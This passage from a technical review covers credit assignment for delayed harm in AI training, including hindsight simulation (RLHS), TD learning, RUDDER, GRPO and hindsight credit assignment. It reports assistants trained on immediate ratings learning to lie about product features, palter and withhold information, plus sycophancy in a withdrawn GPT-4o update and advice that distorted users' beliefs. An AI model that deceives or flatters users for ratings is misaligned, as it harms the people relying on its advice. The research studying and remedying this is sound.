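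No other group appears to have repeated either experiment as of December 2026. The closest independent work is *ReTTT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose agents also retrain themselves during a task. Every five steps, an agent writes lessons from what has happened, checks them against the log, revises older ones and trains on the result. It learns to reproduce the lessons and receives no retrospective score, so *ReTTT* tests the related idea that an agent should interpret its experience before training on it.

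On 140 household tasks from ALFWorld, a standard text-based benchmark, the method succeeded 63.6% of the time with the model Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 51.4% after training on the raw record of actions and observations and 47.1% with no training. The difference was greatest on long tasks, where training on the raw record gave no improvement (38.7% with or without it) but the lessons raised success to 53.3%. When the agent could not revise or replace old lessons, its overall success dropped to 57.9%, which gives some support for correcting earlier judgements as new evidence arrives. These success rates are based on the benchmark's criteria rather than the agent's own evaluator.

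Li and colleagues also found that success fell to 56.4% when they froze the model that writes the lessons instead of letting it keep learning. Hong and colleagues froze their evaluator, but the two choices are compatible, because Li and colleagues check each lesson against the log with fixed rules, while a retrospective score has no such check.

*ReTTT* reports averages over three seeds but no measure of spread. Every average in the main comparison equals a whole number of tasks, which would be unlikely if the three runs had differed. The seeds may therefore provide little information about how much the results vary.

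A cheaper alternative to retraining is to let the agent try again with notes on its earlier attempts. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) compares RSD, a method for training hindsight into an agent's weights, with Reflexion, which only adds the agent's written self-criticism to its next prompt. On ALFWorld with an 8-billion-parameter model, RSD succeeded 76.6% of the time in a single attempt. Reflexion succeeded 66.1% of the time with one attempt, 76.0% with two and 80.7% with three. RSD beat Reflexion with two attempts in all six combinations of benchmark and model size, but Reflexion with three attempts beat RSD in four and tied in one. Retraining may therefore be unnecessary when a task can be restarted, as when a robot can put everything back, but a company that has signed a bad contract usually can't repeat the same season.

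## What changes when advice is rated after its outcome?

A robot's log soon shows when it has packed a cupboard badly, but the harm from a chatbot's bad advice usually comes after the conversation is over, and it falls on the user. Someone who rates the conversation as it ends therefore has to guess how things will turn out, and what the assistant said throughout the conversation has influenced that guess.

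In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens as a result before collecting a rating. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, simply delaying human feedback would also help. Simulation avoids the wait without exposing real people to the results of bad advice.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

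Suppose the conversation ends at step k. The user's utility is the discounted sum of the rewards over the next N steps:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), for t from k to k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the user does, and r reflects the user's own preferences. The foresight value is the utility the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the expected utility under a world model, a simulator that is not given the conversation. The assistant's words can affect both values by changing what the user does next, but they can change how well a given action is expected to turn out only in the foresight value.

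For a customer with one firm requirement, the experiments value buying nothing at 0 and buying something that fails the requirement at −1. A suitable purchase is worth the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option is worth 1.

Suppose the customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. If the assistant claims that the cheapest one has 8K and the customer is 90% convinced, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The hindsight value is −1. A more persuasive lie raises the foresight value, but the hindsight value stays at −1 as long as the customer buys.

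Raters seem to judge behaviour by how they imagine it will turn out. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often prefer unfinished behaviour when they can picture it ending well.

### From a purchase to a training signal

In RLHS, a language model plays the customer. It talks to the chatbots of two online stores, reasons in writing about its options, and buys one of three items or none. The world model supplies the outcome. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only whether the item it bought meets the requirement, much as a real buyer would. With oracle hindsight, it receives all the outcome information. The customer then chooses the store that served it better.

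Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice, including 10,000 for training, and tried two main ways of learning from them. PPO relies on a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the assistant, without using a reward model.

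Comparing two conversations avoids a weakness of the robots' scoring system, in which any action scoring above 50 became more probable even if a much better one was available. The method the paper calls RLHF also uses comparisons, but the customer chooses between the stores before learning the outcome, rather than after it as in RLHS. Both methods use ratings from a language model, so neither literally trains on human feedback.

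*Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents by scoring the same recorded response with and without knowledge of its consequence.

### What the theorem proves

The paper's appendix asks how far an evaluator who sees N later steps can differ from one who sees everything. It assumes that rewards stay between a minimum and a maximum, that γ is below 1, and that the evaluator chooses between two histories A and B with some noise:

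P(prefers A) = σ(β(R_A − R_B))

R is the return, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A larger β means that the evaluator picks the better history more reliably. The theorem states that, after N steps of hindsight, the probability lies within

σ(β(R_A − R_B ± E)), where E = γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

In the proof, the two histories can differ by at most r_max − r_min at each later step the evaluator has not seen, and E is the discounted sum of these maximum differences. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, E is 18 at N = 0, 6.3 at N = 10 and 0.09 at N = 50. At γ = 0.99, E falls below 0.1 only after more than 750 steps.

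The theorem shows that with enough hindsight, the evaluator's choices get arbitrarily close to those of an evaluator with full information. But it assumes the displayed outcomes are the true ones, so it doesn't account for simulator error. It also doesn't prove that training on those choices with PPO or DPO will produce a better policy.

The theorem also differs from the argument about persuasion in how it treats the future. It takes ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, where the evaluator ignores future rewards, whereas a persuaded customer imagines the future the assistant promised. If the imagined rewards stay within the same limits as the actual ones, the customer's error can reach 2E, since one may be high while the other is low. The error still shrinks at the same rate as N grows, so the conclusion holds.

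### Three kinds of advice

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. They advised on products, restaurants and online courses, with three options in each case. Each option had a price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The assistant could see this information, but the customer saw at most the prices. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the world model in the main tests.

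For Llama-2-7B in the product marketplace, the results were as follows, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight with a small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate rating | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

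An average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their one requirement. They would have done better to buy nothing, yet their satisfaction was almost perfect. Hindsight training made the advice useful on average, although 0.18 is still low. A score of 1 isn't always possible, because sometimes no option is suitable. Restaurant and course advice followed the same pattern with Llama-3-8B.

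### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with answers from two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and one on partial hindsight. Ten people used each version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or the price, and they saw answers the model had written in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

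| Version | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| RLHS | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are practically identical. Their difference of 0.05 is about a third of its standard error, so a company that collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either version. The two versions differ clearly on the other three measures.

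Immediate ratings also became more informative once the advice was more honest. Liang and colleagues found that these ratings correlated with true utility for the RLHS version, but found no significant correlation for the RLHF version.

The p-values for the main differences are all below 0.0001, which makes the result look a little more general than it is. The calculation assumes that the 200 participants are independent, but those in the same scenario reacted to the same prepared answers. The study is strong evidence about ten scenarios and weaker evidence about the other 1,190 in the test set. However, Liang and colleagues report that RLHS was consistently ahead across the ten, so one or two odd cases can't explain the gap.

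In a separate check on the simulated customer, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios. The language model's preferred store matched the majority's choice every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a true mismatch rate of up to about 26%.

### Hindsight or just more information?

The outcome in these tests reveals one hidden fact, which is whether the product has the required feature. An evaluator with access to the product table could catch a lie about the feature during the conversation, without simulating the outcome. The experiments don't compare RLHS with this kind of fact-checking, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on hindsight.

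*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up paper by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), suggests why fact-checking might fall short. They examined what the assistants trained on immediate ratings claimed about the cheapest product. When the required feature was missing, the share of cases in which Llama-3-8B claimed it was present rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it still had much the same information about the products but no longer reported it faithfully.

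Training also increased paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risks. After controlling for other kinds of misleading language, the researchers found that paltering was associated with a drop in the customer's utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. A fact-checker could pass every sentence of such an answer, but a customer who ends up with the wrong product has a reason to rate it lower. This is a reason to expect outcome ratings to work better than fact-checking, but the follow-up didn't test RLHS, so there is still no direct comparison.

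The effects of marketplace training also carried over to general tests of truthfulness and privacy. Liang and colleagues tested this with HaluEval, in which a model judges whether a text contains invented information, and TrustLLM, a broader collection of tests.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
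| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on hallucination tests | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, shift towards the user's preference (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

RLHS also beat RLHF on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common falsehoods. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test where random guessing would score about 0.5, the gains over the original model are small, at 0.01 to 0.04. In question answering, most of the gap between the two methods arises because RLHF lowered the model's score. On TrustLLM, accuracy on the hallucination tests rises by 0.06 and refusals rise by 0.09, but the shift towards the user's preference falls by only about 0.02. None of these figures has error bars. The effects of learning to sell televisions seem to carry over to other tasks, with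 honest selling helping a little and dishonest selling doing some harm.

### When are simulator errors harmless?

A simulated outcome may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors "are independent of the outputs presented to the user", so the assistant has no incentive to distort them. This is right about lies about a particular purchase, because a simulator that wrongly treats a television as having 8K does so whatever the assistant said. The simulator's prompt has to leave out the conversation, as they suggest. If the assistant's own model acts as the simulator, it should be a frozen copy, because otherwise training the assistant could change the simulator too.

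However, the assistant still influences which purchase the customer makes, and the simulator may be less accurate for some purchases than for others. In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television that plays 3D films. Option B plays them and costs $1,475. Option C costs $953, but its 3D capability is unspecified. Suppose half of televisions like C play 3D films. Buying C is then worth 0 on average, and buying B is worth 0.82. If the simulator sets the chance at 95%, C appears to be worth 0.90 and B only 0.66. Training will then favour an assistant that steers customers to C, even if everything it tells them is true.

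Harms that the simulator leaves out have the same effect. In the contract example, an adviser trained with a simulator that doesn't include shortages would recommend the cheap contract. The independence argument therefore removes one reason to deceive, but training can still reward advice that causes harms the simulator leaves out.

The test with the small simulator is somewhat reassuring. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training with PPO, true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. But checking whether a product has a listed feature is among the easiest simulation tasks. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as world models do. A more capable assistant might also get better at finding cases that its simulator overrates, and tests on small models can't show which effect would be larger.

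Even a perfect simulator can give the customer too little information to rate the advice accurately. In a failure case from the paper, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight says that only A does. The customer buys A, confirms that it has the racks and has no reason to complain. If the third option lacks them, the purchase is worth 770/950, or 0.81, and the lost 0.19 never affects the rating. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, although the claim that only A has the racks is also false. To notice the loss, the customer would need to know what buying B would have been like.

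The simulated customer is another source of error. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared training on whole simulated conversations with training on single answers, which needs no simulated user. The assistant trained on single answers beat all those trained with role-playing language models, and only a more human-like simulator closed the gap. The test measured general helpfulness rather than the results of advice, but the customer in RLHS is also a role-playing language model. One remedy is to check simulated users against real ones. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), judges compare simulated conversations with a real one, and a model uses their comments to improve its description of the user. This can make a simulated customer talk more like the real one, but a record of the conversation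 doesn't include what happened to the real customer a month later.

### Beyond a single purchase

These experiments measure long-term outcomes by a single purchase, the result of which is known immediately. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulation, and that people can value the same outcome differently. Chatbots also affect people over weeks and months, in ways that no product table would record.

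In the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI gave too much weight to short-term ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it launched the update because of the users' positive reactions. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later.

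In OpenAI's user tests, as in the shoppers' immediate ratings, people liked a model that wasn't serving them well. The case is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. No one tested whether later ratings would have prevented the problem. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of either.

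Later ratings are one possible remedy for sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives another, a policy that stays as close as possible to the usual RLHF result without becoming more sycophantic than the original model. This approach requires a way to measure sycophancy, but no knowledge of what happens to the user afterwards.

Another easy option is to ask raters to think further ahead. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), 159 people rated advice on how much they preferred it immediately and how much they expected it to help in the longer term. They expected one retrained model to help more than the original, but also rated it as more harmful. Both ratings are still foresight feedback, and the study didn't measure what the advice led to.

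Advice can look much worse when researchers measure its real outcomes. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal topics with a sycophantic AI came closer to preferring it over friends and family for advice than users of a neutral AI did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was small, but simulating one decision at a time would miss it.

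Waiting for real outcomes also has limits, even if the assistant doesn't manipulate them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had drafted and soon regretted it, which is the kind of harm a later rating would catch. But most users who acted on false beliefs the AI had confirmed, for example by ending relationships or moving house, still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. The researchers could see regret only if users mentioned it in the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later. Those who didn't would probably still rate the advice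 well, however long the evaluator waited.

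## How does temporal-difference learning handle delayed harm?

Rating advice after its outcome requires either waiting for the outcome or simulating it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton named in 1988, requires neither. The agent keeps a running prediction of future rewards and corrects it at every step, so information about a loss spreads back to the choices that lead to it without an evaluator rereading the log. Any argument for re-scoring therefore has to use TD learning as its baseline.

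The prediction is a value function V, where V(s) estimates the return from state s onwards under the current policy. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′ and receives a reward r, the TD error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms are a new estimate of the return, made one step later, and the last is the old estimate. The update moves V(s) a fraction α of the way towards the new estimate, where α is the learning rate. Since the new estimate contains V(s′), the agent learns one estimate from another, which is called bootstrapping.

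Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute journey. After 25 minutes the driver is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. TD learning raises the original estimate towards 50 straight away. A Monte Carlo method, which learns only from complete returns, doesn't change the estimate until the driver gets home.

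Suppose V is already accurate in the original contract example, with γ = 1 and a policy that picks each contract half the time. V is 0.5 before the choice, and the losses still to come make it −10 after the cheap contract and −2 after the secure one. Signing the cheap contract gives a TD error of 8 − 10 − 0.5 = −2.5, and signing the secure one gives 5 − 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. Actor-critic methods, which train a policy on errors like these, would penalise the cheap contract on the day of signing, by the same amount in lucky and unlucky seasons. Re-scoring tries to produce the same change of sign, but TD learning needs no hindsight to do so once V is accurate.

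### How information about the shortage travels back

Learning V can take a long time. Suppose now that the cheap contract always leads to the shortage. There are three states between the choice and the loss, all values start at zero, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. Leaving out the immediate reward of 8 for the moment, one-step TD updates give these values:

| After season | Original choice | First state after | Second state after | Third state after |
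|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.56 | −5.42 |
| 4 | −0.002 | −0.074 | −1.046 | −6.878 |

In the first season, only the value of the last state before the shortage changes, by 0.1 × (−20) = −2. The effect then moves back one state per season, and each state's first change is a tenth as large as that of the state after it. The value of the original choice first changes in the fourth season, by −0.002. A Monte Carlo update changes it by −2 in the first season.

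With the reward of 8 included, a buyer who signs the cheap contract every season needs 32 seasons of one-step updates before the contract's estimated value turns negative. With Monte Carlo updates, the estimate is negative after one season, at 0.1 × (8 − 20) = −1.2.

Between these extremes are n-step returns, which add up n actual rewards and then use V for the rest. In this example, the shortage affects the original choice in the first season only if n is at least 4. The λ-return averages n-step returns of every length, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights shrink:

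G(λ) = (1 − λ)(G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + …) + λᵀ⁻¹G

Here Gₙ is the n-step return, T is the number of steps left in the episode, G is the full return, and the sum in brackets stops at n = T − 1. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD, and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo. In the contract example, T is 4. If we leave out the 8, the shorter returns are all zero in the first season, so the first change is −2λ³, which is −0.25 at λ = 0.5 and −1.46 at λ = 0.9.

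This helps much less when the delay is long. With ninety steps between the choice and the loss, λ = 0.9 gives the original choice less than a ten-thousandth of the Monte Carlo change. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) object that such methods use time as a proxy for relevance. Time is often a good enough proxy. In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) found that standard actor-critic methods remain preferable when informative feedback closely follows the action.

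### Bias and variance

Monte Carlo returns assign later harm to the original choice in a single update, but they also include everything else that happens later, such as price swings and breakdowns unrelated to the contract. They are right on average but vary a lot from season to season. One-step TD targets vary less, but they are biased as long as V is wrong.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between Monte Carlo and TD learning with eight episodes. One goes from state A to state B and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1, so the average return from B is 0.75. Monte Carlo values A at 0, because the only episode that visited A earned nothing. TD learning, applied repeatedly to the same data, values A at 0.75, because A led to B. If the reward after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there, 0.75 is the better prediction. An evaluator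 that re-scores a contract from one season's log has much the same limitation as Monte Carlo, unless it knows something about how such contracts usually turn out.

A middle setting of n or λ often works best. In Sutton and Barto's tests on a 19-state random walk, intermediate values gave the smallest errors over the first ten episodes.

Bias can also be permanent. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a choice whose two results look identical to the agent. Suppose the buyer's screen looks the same after either contract. V then gives both situations the same value, −6 if the policy picks each contract half the time. The cheap contract appears to be worth 8 − 6 = 2 and the secure one 5 − 6 = −1. Whatever the shared value is, the cheap contract appears to be worth 3 more, so one-step TD learning ranks it higher however long training lasts. Monte Carlo returns would eventually correct this, and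 so could an evaluator that sees in the log which contract the buyer signed.

### When late harm becomes missing harm

TD learning has convergence guarantees when the agent can tell relevant states apart. For a fixed policy, one-step TD learning converges to the correct values if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Q-learning, a TD method that estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to the values of the best policy if the agent also keeps trying every action in every state. Most of these proofs assume a table with a separate entry for each state, so they don't cover large neural networks.

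If the conditions hold and the reward includes the shortage, TD learning reaches the right answer. Re-scoring can't improve on that answer, but it may reach it faster or more cheaply. This could matter a great deal to a company that can't afford 32 bad seasons. A language model with prior information about how supply contracts fail might lower a contract's score after a single shortage.

If the shortage affects a hospital and nobody reports it, the same guarantees lead to the wrong choice. The estimated value of signing the cheap contract converges to 8, and more data only makes that estimate more precise.

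Trainers can also set up a task in ways that effectively remove late harm from what the agent learns. Discounting does this gradually, by shrinking a distant loss until ordinary variation in sales can easily hide it. Lowering the discount factor γ changes the values the agent is trying to learn, while lowering λ also weakens the first signal from a distant loss but, under the conditions above, leaves the final values unchanged.

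Temporal-difference learning counts rewards after an episode's final step as zero, so a shortage on day 40 never enters the return of a 30-day episode, even with no discounting (γ = 1). Suppose the agent signs one contract per episode, at a uniformly random step, and can't tell how much time is left. If the contract causes a shortage three steps later, the shortage falls within an episode of L steps in (L − 3)/L of cases.

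The original cheap contract is worth 8 − 0.7 × 10 = 1 in ten-step episodes, and the secure one is worth 5 − 0.7 × 2 = 3.6. In four-step episodes they are worth 5.5 and 4.5, so the agent learns to prefer the cheap contract. The share of shortages that fall inside the episode has the same effect as γ³ did earlier, with the same break-even point of 0.375.

If the business carries on after the cut-off, trainers can use V for the last state instead of zero. This works only if some episodes are long enough to record the shortages, or start with older contracts still running, because otherwise the training data for V contain no such losses. The reserve for 28 days of reduced orders in SMB Bench serves a similar purpose but follows a fixed rule.

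### Moving the reward to the decision

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) handles delayed rewards by changing when the agent receives them. It trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to predict an episode's total return at every step. The change in that prediction at each step becomes the step's new reward. A final correction covers any remaining error, so the new rewards add up to the original return.

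In the original contract example, where the shortage is a matter of chance, a perfect predictor outputs −2 once the agent has signed the cheap contract. The prediction falls to −12 if the shortage occurs and rises to 8 if it doesn't. Signing the cheap contract therefore receives its expected outcome, −2, in every season, and the day of the possible shortage receives the effect of chance, −10 or +10. Signing the secure contract receives 3.

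Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and give every policy the same expected return. They therefore have the same best policies. RUDDER preserves each episode's total reward, so a poor predictor can slow learning without changing which policy is best. The agent may still fail to find that policy in practice, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method can introduce spurious rewards.

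Hindsight re-scoring lacks this protection because an evaluator's scores don't have to add up to the return. For the same reason, an evaluator can penalise a harm that the reward formula leaves out. RUDDER can't, because its predictor learns only from the recorded return.

The researchers tested RUDDER on small artificial tasks. In one, an agent on a grid earns small rewards for moving away from a bomb, but going to defuse it gives a 50% chance of a 1,000 reward at the end. RUDDER learned faster than TD, Monte Carlo and tree-search methods at every delay, based on 100 trials each, and its advantage over TD learning grew exponentially with the delay.

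How much a longer delay slows TD learning depends partly on the learning rate. In the contract example, with α fixed at 0.1, each extra state adds about ten seasons to the time it takes for half the loss to reach the original choice. If α falls as 1/n, where n is the number of seasons so far, each extra state eventually multiplies that time by about 2.7. This is the kind of exponential growth that Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe.

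The results on 52 Atari games were less decisive. RUDDER learned faster than a PPO baseline on 32 games and slower on 20. Its final score was higher on 29 games and lower on 23. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time. The clearest gains came in four games that the researchers had chosen because the rewards in them are delayed.

These experiments date from 2018 and give little evidence of how a similar method would work with today's language-model agents. Later researchers also tried simpler ways of dividing up a return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one, IRCR, which spreads the return evenly over all steps.

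### The same credit for every step

Even credit is also common in the training of language-model agents. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a variant of PPO that does without a value function. This saves memory but also removes the bootstrapping. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i receives an advantage

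Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average R) / standard deviation of R

where R is the final reward. In the usual version, every token of an attempt, meaning every word or piece of a word that the model writes, receives this same number. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also describes a version that rewards intermediate steps, but someone then has to supply those rewards.

In an example group of eight seasons, the agent signs the secure contract in four and the cheap one in the other four. Each secure season returns 5. Two of the cheap seasons have a shortage and return −12, and the other two return 8. The advantages are 0.41 for each secure season, 0.77 for each cheap season without a shortage and −1.60 for each cheap season with one. When no shortage follows, signing the cheap contract gets the highest advantage in the group, and so does every routine freight order in the same season.

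The average is still right, at −0.41 for the cheap contract and 0.41 for the secure one. Routine orders occur in both good and bad seasons, so their credit largely cancels out over many groups. The main drawback of uniform credit is noise, which grows with the length of the run. Zhang considers it tolerable when a model writes a single answer but not when an agent takes dozens of turns. A group also provides no signal if all eight seasons end with the same return, because every advantage is then zero.

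*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that most language-model training relies on Monte Carlo updates, and leaves open whether more bootstrapping would help. *GRPO-λ* (2025) offers some evidence that it might. It adapts λ-style credit assignment to GRPO and reports better results on five mathematics benchmarks, but those tasks don't test harm that appears after the answer.

Another method, GiGPO, looks for a state that several attempts share and compares what happened after each action taken there. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that this comparison becomes unreliable when few attempts share a state or when most of them took the same action there.

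*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo et al., 2026) adds a language-model judge to GRPO. The judge labels each turn by whether it follows the task's rules, properly uses known information and makes progress. Fixed rules convert these labels into credit, and breaking a core requirement outweighs any progress. A 9-billion-parameter model averaged 65.1 across three sets of agent tasks with this method and 55.2 with GRPO alone.

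The judge's input normally includes up to five earlier turns and the immediate result of the current one. Zhong and colleagues also tried including five later turns, using a 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. The later turns raised task completion from 51.3% to 54.5% when the input left out the agent's written reasoning, but lowered it from 51.5% to 49.7% when the reasoning was included. With one training run per setting and 585 test tasks, both differences could be due to chance. The judge's questions are also mainly about information the agent already had, so this is a weak test of whether hindsight helps with delayed harm.

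## How do hindsight credit assignment methods trace an outcome to earlier actions?

ProCAP's judge assesses each turn, whereas hindsight credit assignment (HCA), which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, calculates a probability. It compares how likely the agent is to have taken an action, given what happened later, with how likely the policy originally was to choose it. If the buyer is more likely to have signed the cheap contract given that a shortage followed, that contract gets a larger share of the loss.

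Let π(a | s) be the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and let h(a | s, s′) be the probability that the agent took a in s, given that it later reached s′. The hindsight ratio is h/π. By Bayes' rule, it equals the probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s, divided by the probability of reaching s′ when the policy chooses the action in s. A ratio above 1 means the action made the later state more likely, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

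The state-conditional formula uses this ratio to weight each later reward:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σ γᵏ × h(a | s, sₖ)/π(a | s) × rₖ ], for k ≥ 1

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and sₖ and rₖ are the state and reward k steps later. E is the average over all the policy's runs from s, including those in which it chose an action other than a.

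In practice, h comes from a classifier that takes a state and a later outcome and learns to predict which action the agent took in that state. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is often easier than learning to simulate the environment, because there are usually far fewer actions than states.

### The contract example in hindsight

Suppose the buyer picks each contract half the time, γ = 1, and the later state shows only whether a shortage has occurred. Half of the cheap contracts and a tenth of the secure ones end in a shortage, so 30% of all seasons have one. Given a shortage, the probability that the buyer had signed the cheap contract is 0.25/0.30 = 0.833. The policy picks that contract with probability 0.5, so the ratio is 0.833/0.5 = 1.667. For the secure contract, the ratio is 0.167/0.5 = 0.333.

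| | Cheap contract | Secure contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratio after a shortage | 1.667 | 0.333 |
| Expected later cost | 0.3 × 1.667 × (−20) = −10 | 0.3 × 0.333 × (−20) = −2 |
| Immediate reward | 8 | 5 |
| Expected return | −2 | 3 |

These are the true expected returns. In any one season with a shortage, the formula assigns a loss of 33.3 to the cheap contract and 6.7 to the secure one, whichever the buyer signed. So when a secure contract fails, the failure still counts mainly against the cheap one. An evaluator with only that season's log would probably mark down the secure contract, but the classifier has learned the odds from many seasons.

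This probability also depends on the policy. If the buyer starts picking the cheap contract only one season in ten, the probability that a shortage was preceded by a cheap contract falls to 0.357. Dividing by 0.1 gives a ratio of 3.57, and the expected cost is still 0.14 × 3.57 × (−20) = −10. A classifier that kept giving the old 0.833 would put the cost at −23.3. Ramesh and colleagues explain that trainers therefore usually fit the classifier only to the latest runs.

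HCA also has a return-conditional version, which asks how likely the action was given the total return G:

A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a | s)/h(a | s, G)) × G ]

Here the average covers only runs that start with a, and A is the advantage, the amount by which a's average return exceeds the policy's. The proof requires that every action could have produced every return that occurs. The contract example breaks this condition because each of its four possible returns (8, −12, 5 and −15) can come from only one of the contracts, so h is always 1. The formula then gives advantages of −1 and 1.5 instead of the correct −2.5 and 2.5.

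Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small artificial tasks, averaging 100 runs of each. One task resembled the earlier case where bootstrapping fails because the buyer's screen looks the same after either contract. Monte Carlo returns worked there, but less well when the researchers added random rewards between the first choice and the final result. The state-conditional version was the most robust to this noise. The return-conditional version did no better than the Monte Carlo baseline, because the return it conditions on included the noise.

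### When the later state gives the choice away

That task suited the state-conditional version because the middle states contained no information about the first choice. Their ratios were therefore 1, and their random rewards cancelled out of the comparison between actions. In most environments, later states do contain such information. If the buyer's screen shows which contract is in force, then after a shortage the probability that the buyer signed the cheap contract is either 1 or 0, and the ratio is 2 for the contract the buyer signed and 0 for the other.

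The average costs are still −10 and −2, but the estimates vary much more between seasons. The variance of the estimated cost difference between the contracts rises from 149 to 416. The formula also starts to count unrelated events. A fall in retail prices has nothing to do with the supplier, but the screen on that day still shows the contract, so the formula counts the price fall against the contract.

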